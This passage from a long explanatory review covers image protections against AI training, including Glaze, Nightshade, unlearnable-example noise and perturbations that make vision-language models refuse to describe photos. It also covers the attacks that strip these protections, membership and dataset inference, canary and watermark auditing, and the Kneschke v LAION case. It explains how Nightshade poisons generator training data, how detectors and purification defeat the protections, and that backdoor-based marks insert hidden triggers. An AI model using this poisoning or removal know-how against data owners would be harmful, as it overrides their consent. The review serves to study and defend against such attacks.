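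Preparing one photo with general questions took about 46 minutes on a GPU, so an album of 25 would take about 19 hours. The owner needs the model's weights to compute the noise, so they can't do this directly on closed commercial models. In longer conversations, refusals dropped from 88% to about 70%. Mild random noise reduced refusals almost to zero. Shao and colleagues consider this an insufficient countermeasure because the same noise lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 92% to about 80%, but a stranger who wants to know where one photo was taken would probably accept that loss.

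The protection also affects people the owner wants to share photos with. A blind friend whose phone uses one of the target models to describe photos would get the refusal too. In *Who Can See Through You?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), who developed another defence against VLMs that infer private attributes, criticise existing methods for often degrading image quality or interfering with the vision-based functions of social media.

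ImageProtector protects only the picture that carries its noise, so it has no effect if someone photographs Berg on a tram and asks a model who she is. DP2-VL is meant to cover that case by keeping the model from ever learning her face. An owner could in principle want both, but the two patterns would have to share the same 8 levels of change per colour value.

Recognising a particular person doesn't always require training, either. Ego, a method from Seifi, Gardier and colleagues (2026) at Toyota Motor Europe, lets a VLM recognise a named person, pet or object from one or a few reference photos. The model picks out the visual tokens that best represent the subject, stores them with the name, and receives them again alongside each new picture. The intended use is a personal assistant that recognises its user's family and belongings. Because the weights never change, DP2-VL has no fine-tuning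 to disrupt. Its noise might still corrupt the stored tokens if the owner had computed it for the right encoder, but a stranger could avoid the noise by using a single unprotected photo.

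## Glaze, Nightshade and how long image protections last

MMGuard and DP2-VL date from 2026, so other researchers have had only months to attack them. Glaze and Nightshade are older and far more widely used. A team at the University of Chicago released Glaze in March 2023 for artists whose style others were copying with image generators, and described its companion Nightshade that October. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports 740,000 downloads by June 2023. A year later the figure was 3.75 million, according to Fu, writing for the university's computer science department. By June 2025 people had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*. The number of artists using them is probably much smaller, since anyone who updates the software downloads it again.

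### Glaze changes the apparent style

Glaze is aimed at someone who saves about twenty pictures by one artist, fine-tunes an image generator on them and then asks for new pictures in that artist's style. The artist runs Glaze before publishing. It picks a style *T* that is unlike the artist's own and has a generator redraw the artwork *x* in that style, which gives a second picture, Ω(*x*, *T*). It then looks for a small change *δ* that makes the original resemble the redrawn picture in the features Φ that a generator extracts:

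$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\ \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big) \qquad \text{with } |\delta| < p$$

In Glaze, the limit *p* caps a measure of how different two pictures look to people. Both pictures show the same subject, so nearly all of the change is in style. Shan and colleagues found that Fawkes and LowKey, older tools for portraits, were poor at protecting style because they shift every feature at once.

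More than 1,100 artists took part in the evaluation of Glaze, and they rated its protection successful in about 93% of cases, compared with about 5% when the generator had trained on unaltered pictures. An imitation counted as a success for Glaze if it was ugly or in the wrong style. The rate was still 87% when Glaze had altered only a quarter of an artist's pictures, and it stayed above 85% when the Glaze team tried several countermeasures of their own.

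### Nightshade changes the apparent content

Nightshade is meant to damage the generator. An altered picture of a dog might still look like a dog to people, while the features a model extracts from it resemble those of a cat. If enough such pictures enter the training data with the caption "dog", the generator starts drawing cats when users ask for dogs.

Earlier poisoning attacks needed to control close to 20% of the training set. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) needed far less because a generator may train on billions of pictures, but only a small number of them show any one concept. About a hundred altered pictures could corrupt a concept, and 200 succeeded more than 84% of the time. The number needed grows with the number of clean pictures of the same thing, to roughly 2% of them. Nightshade is therefore a way for artists to act together against companies that train base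 models, and it does little to protect an individual artist's pictures from a fine-tuner.

### What carries over to vision-language models

Glaze probably gives very little protection against VLM fine-tuning. While setting up their experiments, Shan and colleagues ran a captioning model on the altered artworks, and it still described them correctly. They explained that Glaze changes an image's style, whereas captions describe its content. Someone who fine-tunes a VLM on glazed photographs of Anna Berg would still have usable pictures of a woman with a cello, and could add her name to the captions. Glaze might disrupt a VLM trained to recognise artists' styles, but the Glaze evaluation measured only generated pictures.

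Nightshade's approach is closer to what a data owner would want against VLMs, since captions describe content. But it computes its changes for the features of image generators, and most VLMs use a different kind of encoder. MEM's noise failed on a CLIP model with an unfamiliar architecture, so there is little reason to expect Nightshade's changes to work across the larger difference between image generators' encoders and those of most VLMs.

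Glaze's good results with partly protected portfolios are also a poor guide to how well partial protection works against VLMs. Shan and colleagues say Glaze gets these results because a generator's output varies continuously, so even a weakened cloak leaves enough of the wrong style to spoil the imitation. They point out that in face recognition, a weakened cloak often lowers the model's confidence without changing its answer. A VLM that names the person in a photo is much more like a face recogniser than an image generator. This fits the DP2-VL results, where protecting most of a person's photos was not enough.

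The history of attacks on Glaze and Nightshade is relevant to the newer VLM protections, because these also rely on small pixel changes that the owner makes once, before publishing.

### How the protections held up

Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. For each of ten artists, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, once on 18 protected pictures and once on unprotected ones. Five paid annotators compared the two models' pictures for each of ten prompts. The score is the share of votes for the picture from the model trained on protected pictures, so 50% means the tool made no difference and 0% means it worked perfectly.

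Glaze did worse than its makers had reported even when nobody tried to remove it. With an ordinary fine-tuning script, imitations made from protected pictures won 30% of the comparisons, whereas the original evaluation implied 10% at most. The script differed from the one in the original evaluation mainly in its software library, model and settings, all of which the imitator chooses. Processing the pictures with existing tools raised the median score to 40% or more for all three protections.

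Hönig and colleagues describe their best results as indistinguishable, on average, from imitations of unprotected art, which slightly overstates their results for Glaze. Annotators still preferred the imitation made from unprotected pictures 60% of the time. For most artists, the difference disappeared only when the researchers chose the best of four methods for each picture and compared it with a single imitation made from unprotected art, though a real imitator can also make four attempts. The annotators weren't artists; most of the artists the team approached didn't want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses.

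The Chicago team, which calls itself the Glaze Project, ran the attack and confirmed that it had a significant effect on version 1 of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. The team replied that the processing removes the artist's own detail along with the protection, especially in faces and textured work, so the imitator has less style to learn. It also released version 2.1 with extra resistance. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) had argued in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, had little effect for artists whose work was not already in the generator's training data. That defence doesn't help against the newer attack, whose most effective method scored about the same for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for famous historical ones (42.2%).

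*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects Nightshade's alterations to pictures and neutralises them. Anyone can run Nightshade on their own pictures, so the researchers could produce as many examples as they liked to train a model to recognise the alteration. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures, with no false alarms on clean ones. The system also worked on Glaze and other tools. If the detection rate for Nightshade held outside the laboratory, about 500,000 altered pictures of a concept would have to be in circulation for a hundred to escape detection. The Glaze Project keeps its code closed to make attacks harder, but this attack needed only the program's output.

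A developer who can detect protected pictures could also leave them out of the training data, which would give the artists what they asked for. But Foerster, quoted by the University of Cambridge, says artists who use Nightshade are still at risk of having their work used without consent. Whether removing a protection is illegal circumvention is a separate question.

### Models that already know what they are looking at

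Most attacks on Glaze and Nightshade work by removing the protective perturbations from the images. Unlearnable examples, the family that includes MMGuard, have a further weakness in that some models can learn from the protected images even with the perturbations in place.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, trained six kinds of image classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10 pictures. They found that a classifier learns real features of the pictures in the first few passes over the data, before it starts relying mainly on the noise. By changing how training proceeds after that point, they raised average accuracy on data with Huang and colleagues' noise from 21.5% to 88.5%, compared with 93.2% for ordinary training on clean data. Some other kinds of noise protected the pictures better, limiting accuracy to 67 to 69%. Training took about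 five times as long, which for a run as short as Rao's would mean about an hour and a half instead of 19 minutes.

Fine-tuners seldom start from scratch, though, and a pretrained model can often resist the noise without any special training. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers trained from scratch with ones already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table shows one small architecture's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test pictures after training on protected ones. For comparison, pretrained models that were then trained on clean pictures scored 84.1%.

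| Protection | New model | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| EMN (Huang and colleagues' noise) | 16.4% | 61.8% |
| TUE, designed to transfer between training methods | 10.7% | 82.7% |
| GUE, based on game theory | 13.3% | 23.2% |
| BAIT, proposed by Li and colleagues | 10.2% | 14.4% |

TUE looks like one of the best protections in the first column but gives almost no protection in the second. When Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, the protection gradually returned. This is good evidence that what the model learned in pretraining defeats the noise, as in the toy cello example. Computing the noise on a pretrained surrogate hardly helped; accuracy with EMN was still 59.8%.

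BAIT tries to make the noise stronger than the model's prior knowledge. If *i* is a picture's true class and *j* a different one, the software solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_j),\,y_j\big) \qquad \text{where } \theta \text{ minimises } \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The method trains a surrogate model normally on cat images that carry the cat noise and the label "cat". It also puts the dog noise on a cat image and adjusts that noise until the surrogate answers "dog", so the noise has to override a cat that the model can plainly recognise. The noise survived moderate JPEG compression, but at the harshest setting accuracy rose to 68%, compared with 74% for clean images compressed the same way.

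All these experiments used classifiers with a fixed list of labels, and BAIT needs one noise pattern per label. A captioned photograph has no such label, so BAIT can't be applied directly to a VLM. The weakness BAIT addresses very likely affects VLMs too, because pretrained vision transformers, the usual kind of encoder in a VLM, resisted the older protections even more than the small classifiers did. MMGuard adds its attention losses to address this problem, and its modest results on unfamiliar VLMs look like a partial success.

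### Why protection decays

Hönig and colleagues, following Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, argue that the failures follow from the order in which the two sides act.

Their argument begins with the fact that nobody can alter a copy that someone else has saved. The Glaze Project says artists will re-glaze their pictures as new attacks appear, but this replaces only the version on the artist's own page, not copies on a stranger's disk or in a web archive.

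The fine-tuner also acts after the owner has protected the images, so they can try several methods of defeating the protection and keep the best, or wait for a better one. This applies to anyone patient who wants those particular images, but a company with a product to ship may not wait.

The means of getting round a protection improve over time, partly as a by-product of unrelated work. *Unlearnable* noise and Glaze both have to contend with general image models that people develop for editing photographs. According to *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026), such models can already defeat protections, and further progress may make the problem worse. Protections also improve, but the improvements only help pictures that their owners haven't published yet.

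The conclusion also assumes that every protection weak enough to be acceptable to viewers will eventually fail. No one has proved this, but there is good reason to believe it. People can still see what is in a protected picture, so the information is in the file, and a model that processes images more as people do should be able to extract it.

If all this is right, owners should expect protection to fail eventually, but the argument doesn't show when. Fawkes lasted less than a year against new face recognisers. Hönig and colleagues think Glaze was never safe, because their methods used only techniques that existed before its release. A short period of protection is still worth having for some owners, such as artists, whose styles change much faster than faces do. More than 81% of the artists in the Glaze survey said their style had changed over their career, and half of those were less worried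 about theft of their old styles.

### When raising the cost is enough

Nightshade's developers never promised lasting protection. They wrote that they want to raise the cost of training on unlicensed data, not to break models, in a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024). Ben Zhao, who leads the team, compared using Nightshade to "putting hot sauce in your lunch" to stop colleagues stealing it, according to The Week's *Nightshade*.

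This is a sound answer when the fine-tuner can choose which pictures to use. Someone who needs ten thousand pictures of dogs, for example, doesn't need pictures of particular dogs. If a tenth of the pictures on the web might be altered, checking them takes work, and a collection of openly licensed pictures like GPIC becomes more attractive. Even a breakable protection can work if it makes scraped pictures more trouble to use than the alternative.

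But the deterrent depends on removal staying expensive, and once somebody publishes a good detector, every later fine-tuner can run it for little more than the price of the electricity. Fine-tuners also have to know that the pictures may be protected, because a perturbation that nobody notices can ruin a training run but can't discourage anyone from starting it.

Image protection fails almost completely as a deterrent when the target is a particular person or artist. Someone who wants a model to recognise the cellist Anna Berg can't use pictures of another cellist, and removing the protection from a few dozen photos takes little time. The data owners with the most to lose from fine-tuning are often targeted individually in this way.

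The Glaze Project compares its tools to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful although attackers regularly get past them. The comparison applies to pictures an artist has yet to publish. It does not apply to those already published, because updating a virus scanner protects the same computer, while updating Glaze does nothing for a picture that someone has already downloaded.

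### What owners pay

Glaze took an average of 1.2 minutes per picture on a graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. A portfolio of 300 pictures would take about six hours on the card, or a day and a half without one. Nightshade takes about a minute and a half per picture. The Glaze Project also runs a free, invitation-only web service for artists without a suitable computer, but they must send their unprotected originals to its servers.

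The changes are most visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, so they show more in cartoons than in paintings with rough brushwork. Most artists seem to accept this. Over 92% of those surveyed said they would post work altered at the default strength, and nearly a third would accept changes that anyone can see.

The harm from false confidence is harder to estimate. Hönig and colleagues found that protection varied a great deal between artists, and the tools give users no way to check how well their own style is protected. The Glaze Project warns on its website that Glaze isn't a permanent solution, but artists can't tell from that warning whether the protection on last year's pictures still works.

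How much this matters depends on what the owner would otherwise have done. In the Glaze survey, 53% of the artists who post online expected to post less or take work down because of AI, and more than half of that group thought this would seriously hurt their careers. An illustrator who lives on commissions has to show work somewhere, and is probably better off showing it glazed. Berg can keep her holiday album offline without hurting her career, and a protection that may last a year is a poor reason to publish it.

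## Finding out whether a model was trained on your images

An owner who couldn't prevent the training may still want to prove that it happened. Suppose Jonas Weil finds a VLM online that describes concert photographs, and suspects that somebody fine-tuned it on his. He can test the model or look for documents that show what it was trained on. Claims in both Getty Images v Stability AI and Kneschke v LAION failed for lack of evidence. *Tracking the Copyright of Large Vision-Language Models Through Parameter Learning Adversarial Images* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to fingerprint a model so that its owner can recognise unlicensed copies, but this doesn't help the owner of the data.

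### Testing a single picture

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given sample was in a model's training data. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it has trained on, so the simplest test computes the loss on an image-text pair and treats a low loss as a sign of membership. An owner who doesn't have the training text can prompt the model to describe the image and measure the probability it gives each word. Both methods require access to these probabilities. Anyone can compute them for a downloaded model, but commercial services often show only a few or none.

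Researchers rate such tests by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training picture scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The best test reached 0.82 on the first benchmark for VLMs, introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (2024).

*Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that this result means little. The benchmark's training pictures came from COCO, whose photographs date from before 2014, and its unused pictures were Flickr photos from 2024 or later. Zhu and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell the two groups apart using only the pictures and no VLM output, and it reached 0.99. Another part of the benchmark compared web pictures with images that DALL-E had generated from the same captions, and there fine texture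 alone was enough to identify the group almost every time. The published tests even separated two groups of pictures that had both been in the training data, with AUCs as high as 0.91, so they were evidently detecting differences in date or style.

Controlled benchmarks confirm the objection. When Zhu and colleagues took used and unused pictures from random splits of COCO, no test reached an AUC of 0.6 on any of four families of open VLMs. For *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025), Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues trained a LLaVA-type model entirely on public data, so they knew which pictures it had used. They ran ten tests on 6,000 matched pictures from three stages of training and got AUCs between 0.41 and 0.53. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unused pictures, the best test caught 7.8% of the used ones, compared with 5% for guessing.

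Fine-tuning leaves a clearer trace because it trains on a small set of images repeatedly. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 on charts and scanned documents, with descriptions written by another VLM. After ten passes over the data, tests based on the model's own descriptions reached an AUC of about 0.61 for charts and 0.65 for documents, and identified 16 to 19% of the training images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Tests that used the training text reached 0.75 to 0.79 after three passes. Some of the 0.61 may come from bias in the data, because a classifier with no access to the model scored 0.58 on charts from the same collection.

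Even at these rates, a positive result for one portrait proves little. Suppose the fine-tuner used a tenth of the pictures that Weil checks, and the test correctly flags 17% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The fine-tuner would then have used only about a quarter of the flagged pictures.

Two newer methods look for a stronger signal. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (2026) examines how the model's weights would change if it trained on the sample, so the auditor needs access to the weights. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) is designed for LoRA. The auditor fine-tunes a model once on similar data, uses that run to estimate how much the LoRA weights vary between runs, and generates simulated models to compare with the suspect one. The paper also includes a synthetic dataset to separate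 what a model memorised in fine-tuning from what it had already learned.

### Adding up weak signals

An owner with many pictures can pool the results, which researchers call dataset inference. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models*, trained LLaVA on part of its instruction data and measured how closely its answers resembled the reference answers in the dataset. For single samples, the AUC was only 0.567. They then compared the average similarity *s̄*ₜ for a suspect set with the average *s̄*ᵣ for a reference set that the model had certainly not trained on:

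$$z = \frac{\bar{s}_t - \bar{s}_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2/n_t + \sigma_r^2/n_r}}$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores in each set and *n* the number of samples. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.567 means that training raises the average score by about 0.24 standard deviations. Suppose Weil has 500 suspect portraits and 500 comparable pictures that he never published:

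$$z = \frac{0.24}{\sqrt{1/500 + 1/500}} \approx 3.8$$

If the model had trained on none of the 500 portraits, chance would produce a *z* this high less than once in 10,000 tests. With only 20 pictures in each set, *z* would be about 0.76, which chance would exceed in more than a fifth of tests. If the fine-tuner had used only half of the 500 portraits, the average difference would halve and *z* would fall to 1.9, which chance would exceed about once in 35 tests. The calculation assumes that the pictures are independent, so 500 frames from ten photo sessions would be weaker evidence than 500 unrelated pictures.

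With sets of 100 samples, Hu and colleagues achieved an AUC of 0.96 for detailed image descriptions and 1.00 for reasoning questions. With sets of 20, these fell to 0.72 and 0.93. Owners without a reference set can query the model at two temperatures (a setting for how random its wording is), because its answers to training questions change more between the two. This gave AUCs of 0.83 and 0.94 for sets of 100. Owners who have only images can ask for ten descriptions of each and check how similar they are, because descriptions of training images tend to vary less. Both methods need only the model's text output, but the owner still has to decide how large a difference counts as proof.

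Pooling also amplifies any bias. Suppose Weil's published portraits differ slightly in style from his unpublished ones, and this raises their average score by 0.1 standard deviations in a model that trained on neither. *z* is only 1.6 with 500 pictures in each set, but it rises to 5 with 5,000. Weil would then accuse an innocent developer, with apparent odds of more than a million to one in his favour.

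The validity of a pooled test therefore depends on the reference set. *Dataset Inference* (2021), which introduced the approach for classifiers, sets a maximum error rate in advance and calls any result that doesn't meet it "inconclusive". *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) found that the method still produced false positives unless the owner revealed many samples. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), which combines many weak tests for language models, reported no false positives when it compared two sets of text that the model hadn't been trained on. But those sets were alike, and a photographer's published and unpublished pictures usually differ because photographers tend to publish their best work.

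Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that no membership inference test on ordinary data can prove that a model was trained on it. Measuring the test's false-positive rate would require training the same model without the data in question, which outsiders can't do because they don't know the training set or the exact procedure. Using unpublished drafts for comparison doesn't solve the problem, because publishing a work also changes what other web pages say. A model that never trained on the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to the name "Harry Potter" than to one J. K. Rowling might have chosen instead, because so many other pages mention it.

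The argument rests partly on the difficulty of retraining, which hardly applies to a small fine-tuned model that anyone could retrain in minutes. The secrecy of the training set is still a problem. If Weil knows which base model was used, he can run the same test on it, and a difference that appears only after fine-tuning would be more convincing. However, that difference could still come from somebody else's concert photographs.

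### Asking the model to name a film

*DIS-CO* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a VLM was trained on a film by showing it frames and asking for the title, without offering a choice of answers. The test needs only the model's text output, so it also works on commercial services. The researchers collected 140 frames from each of 100 films, including 40 "neutral" frames per film that show landscapes, objects or minor characters. GPT-4o named the film for 34% of neutral frames from films released by 2022, but for 0.2% of those from films released in 2024, after its training data ends. Across four VLMs, the average AUC for telling older films from new ones by their neutral frames was 0.93.

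The two groups again differ in date. A model may recognise an older film because its training data included trailers, posters and reviews, and recognition rose with box-office revenue. Duarte and colleagues therefore removed frames whose film GPT-4o could also identify from a written description, which lowered the 34% figure to 23%. They also tested ten people, who identified 19% of neutral frames from films they had seen and 2% from films they hadn't. These checks make it likely that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on pictures from the films. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI copied the films themselves, because a model can be trained on far more stills and clips from the web than any person sees.

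DIS-CO needs far more than a single picture. When Duarte and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on a new film, it named the film reliably only after training on about 1,500 different frames. The test is also easy to defeat. Fine-tuning on 500 frames of *Moana* with the label "Copyrighted Content" taught the model to give that label instead of the title, so a model's failure to name a film doesn't prove that it wasn't trained on that film.

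Anna Berg could adapt the idea, since a VLM in the DP2-VL experiments learned people's names from about 25 photographs each. She could show the suspect model and its base model new photographs of herself and of other cellists. If the suspect model names her without also giving her name to the other cellists, and the base model doesn't name her, somebody has very probably trained the suspect model on pictures labelled with her name, though she wouldn't know which pictures.

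### Marks with a known error rate

Owners who plan ahead can make the comparison fair by choosing at random what to publish. A canary is a meaningless string that an owner plants in the data for this purpose. Weil could draw one code at random from a list of 1,000, add it to his captions and keep the list. Later he computes the suspect model's loss on every code and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on his captions, the code he used could be anywhere in the ranking. For a list of *N* codes, Zhang and colleagues prove that

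$$\Pr(\text{rank} \le k \mid \text{not used}) \le \frac{k}{N}$$

If the code is among the first ten, the chance of a false accusation is therefore at most 1%. The proof requires a truly random draw and a code that nobody quotes elsewhere. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which plants canaries in VLM fine-tuning sets of 10,000 examples, checks for coincidence directly by also training models on comparable sets without canaries. Someone who doesn't control the training can't do that and needs the random draw instead.

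Provable data-use auditing, which Zhao and colleagues list among the methods for marking data before release, can apply the same principle to pixels. The owner makes two versions of each picture with different faint marks, publishes one at random and keeps the other. The owner then counts how often the suspect model's score is better for the published version. For a model that never trained on 500 such pictures, the count would be about 250, give or take 11, however unusual the pictures are. A count of 280 or more would occur by chance in about 0.4% of tests.

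Even a sound test of this kind can fail to detect that a model was trained on the owner's images. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) notes that this framework assumes the owner can mark 1 to 10% of the training data, and calls auditing with a smaller share a major challenge. No photographer supplies 1% of LAION-5B, but Weil could easily supply 10% of a set of a few hundred concert pictures.

*Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to mark images so that their owner can test whether an image classifier was trained on them. For each class, the owner picks a random direction in the space of image features and shifts the images' features slightly towards it. Training on the marked images shifts the classifier's weights for that class in the same direction. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a much smaller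 angle between the weights and the chosen direction is unlikely to occur by chance. The test gives the probability of such a close match by chance as a *p*-value, which was below 0.0001 even when only 1% of the training images were marked.

Data owners can also watermark text. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, make small edits so that randomly chosen pairs of words occur together more often, then look for the same pairs in a model's output. They detected the mark in fine-tuned language models with *p* below 0.01, even when marked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning data. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), the owner publishes one rewording of a text, keeps others private and tests whether the published one is more predictable to the model. These methods suit a hospital that publishes thousands of annotated X-rays better than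 a photographer who writes one line per picture.

Some older marks use a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the trained model give a chosen wrong answer. *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that these marks introduce errors into the model. An owner of X-ray data should be reluctant to use them, because the errors could harm patients.

### What works after recaptioning

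A test that depends on the owner's wording won't work if the fine-tuner has recaptioned the images. The table shows how recaptioning affects each kind of test.

| Test | Access to the model | After recaptioning |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the training pair | Token probabilities | Works if the owner has the new captions (AUC 0.75–0.79 after three passes) |
| Confidence in the model's own description | Token probabilities | Weak but measurable (0.61–0.65 after ten passes) |
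| Pooled descriptions of images | Text output | Works in Hu and colleagues' tests, where GPT-4 had written the text |
| Naming a film or person | Text output | Probably fails if the new text omits the name |
| Canary captions and text watermarks | Token probabilities or text output | The mark is gone |
| Marks in the pixels | Scores or weights | The mark is still in the image, but untested on recaptioned VLM data |

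Owners rarely have the new captions. Weil could run a popular captioning model on his portraits and use its captions as a guess at the training text. This might recover some of the advantage, but only if those captions are similar to the fine-tuner's.

Pixel marks look promising because recaptioning doesn't change them. But radioactive data, one such method, relies on a classifier's fixed classes, which a VLM doesn't have. Many fine-tuners also leave the image encoder unchanged, so the language model would have to learn the mark's trace from the encoder's output. Resizing or compression could also weaken the mark.

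### What developers have to publish

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template of July 2025, they name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources, such as licensed collections, user data and synthetic data. They also list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped themselves, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

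The summary doesn't list individual pictures. If it names LAION-5B, Weil can search a copy of that dataset for his portrait's URL, but a match wouldn't prove that the model was trained on the portrait, because the provider may have filtered it out or found the link dead. If the provider did its own scraping, the domains listed may well include a big stock site but probably not Weil's own website. Most small fine-tuners fall below the AI Act's computing-power threshold, so they don't have to publish anything.

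California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, has no such threshold. It applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system available to the public in California, and fine-tuning that materially changes a system's performance expressly triggers the duty to publish documentation. A one-person company offering a fine-tuned VLM to Californians would therefore be covered, but a factory that uses one only internally would not.

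However, the documentation is a high-level summary that covers the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number and kinds of data points, the collection period, and whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information. Weil would learn almost nothing about his portrait from a statement that a model trained on "about 5,000 licensed and publicly available photographs". The law sets no penalty of its own, so a fine-tuner who ignores it may face little risk.

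### What a lawsuit can uncover

Disclosure in court can establish whether a model was trained on a single picture. In the United States, a plaintiff whose complaint survives a motion to dismiss can demand relevant documents, which may include the training files, download logs and captions. In the New York Times's case against OpenAI, the newspaper's side searched training data on computers that OpenAI provided. A fine-tuning set of a few thousand pictures is much easier to search. An expert could compare image fingerprints in minutes and find Weil's portrait even if its caption had been changed.

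Small fine-tuners are not exempt from disclosure, but Weil must first identify one, be able to afford to sue, and have enough evidence to make his claim plausible. A pooled test may help make it plausible even if it falls short of proof, particularly alongside a public summary that names a dataset. Courts often restrict who may inspect the files, and many European countries allow much less disclosure than the United States.

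The fine-tuner may also have deleted the pictures after training. US law requires parties to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so Weil has good reason to send a written demand early. If he spends months on statistical tests first, the fine-tuner may delete the files before that duty begins.

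## Kneschke v LAION: the EU exception for data mining and the opt-out a machine can read

Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, sued LAION over a single copy of one of his pictures. LAION's software made the copy in the second half of 2021, when LAION was building LAION-5B, to check whether the picture matched its caption. Two courts in Hamburg have ruled for LAION, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's appeal in September 2026. The case tests when European law lets someone copy pictures for AI training data without permission, and what an owner must write to forbid it.

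### One preview image

In April 2023 Kneschke found "heaps" of his photos in a LAION dataset and asked for their removal. LAION answered that it held no copies, only a database of links to files that anyone can view online, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). The published list contained only links, but LAION had to download each picture once to compute its CLIP score, and Kneschke based his claim on that download.

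The file was a preview image on the website of a stock agency to which Kneschke had licensed the photograph. Since at least January 2021, the agency had told visitors in its terms not to "use automated programs, applets, bots or the like to access the website", as quoted on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. The clause applied to any purpose and named scraping and downloading as examples. The same wording appeared in the site's source code, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted*.

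Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 2* lists LAION's three defences: the copy was only temporary, it served text and data mining, and the photographer had implicitly consented. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024, and the Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 (case 5 U 104/24). Both courts found that LAION had reproduced the photograph and that the rules on data mining allowed it, but they disagreed about the agency's notice.

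### Articles 3 and 4, condition by condition

The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive defines text and data mining (TDM) as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 contains an exception for scientific research, and Article 4 contains a general one. Germany put them into sections 60d and 44b of its Copyright Act, respectively.

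| Condition | Article 3 (section 60d) | Article 4 (section 44b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may rely on it | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions; in Germany also individual researchers with non-commercial aims | Anyone, including companies |
| Purpose of the copy | TDM for scientific research | TDM for any purpose |
| Access to the work | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
| Keeping the copy | Under secure storage, for the research and for checking its results | Only as long as the mining requires |
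| Owner's reservation | Has no effect | Removes the work from the exception; for works online it must be machine-readable |

Anyone could open the preview image in a browser, and the appeal court treated it as lawfully accessible despite the agency's ban on bots. It considered the ban only as a possible reservation of rights. By contrast, in a 2026 case about the music generator Suno, a Munich court found no lawful access because the company had circumvented YouTube's download restrictions to scrape songs, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

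The Hamburg courts accepted LAION as a research organisation, even though it isn't a university, because it is a non-profit association, gives its results away and, on the evidence, was not under the decisive influence of a private company. Companies can also use LAION-5B, but the appeal court regarded that as inherent in publishing research openly.

The retention rule in Article 4 has a drawback for owners. German law requires the fine-tuner to delete the pictures once they are no longer needed for the mining, but these are the files an owner would want to inspect in a lawsuit.

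Both exceptions cover copying pictures, but neither permits publishing the copies. LAION avoided that problem by publishing links instead of the pictures. Anyone who shares the image files in a public zip file needs a different legal basis.

### Why the agency's notice failed

In 2024 the Regional Court decided the case on the research exception, which no owner can opt out of. It did not decide whether Article 4 applied, but remarked that a reservation written in ordinary language would generally be enough. According to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), the judges had in mind that large language models can process unstructured text.

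The appeal court could also have decided the case on the research exception alone. Freshfields suspects that it went on to consider Article 4 to make its judgment harder to overturn. The court held that comparing a picture with its caption is data mining because it produces information about whether the two match. It then had to decide whether the agency's notice had reserved the rights.

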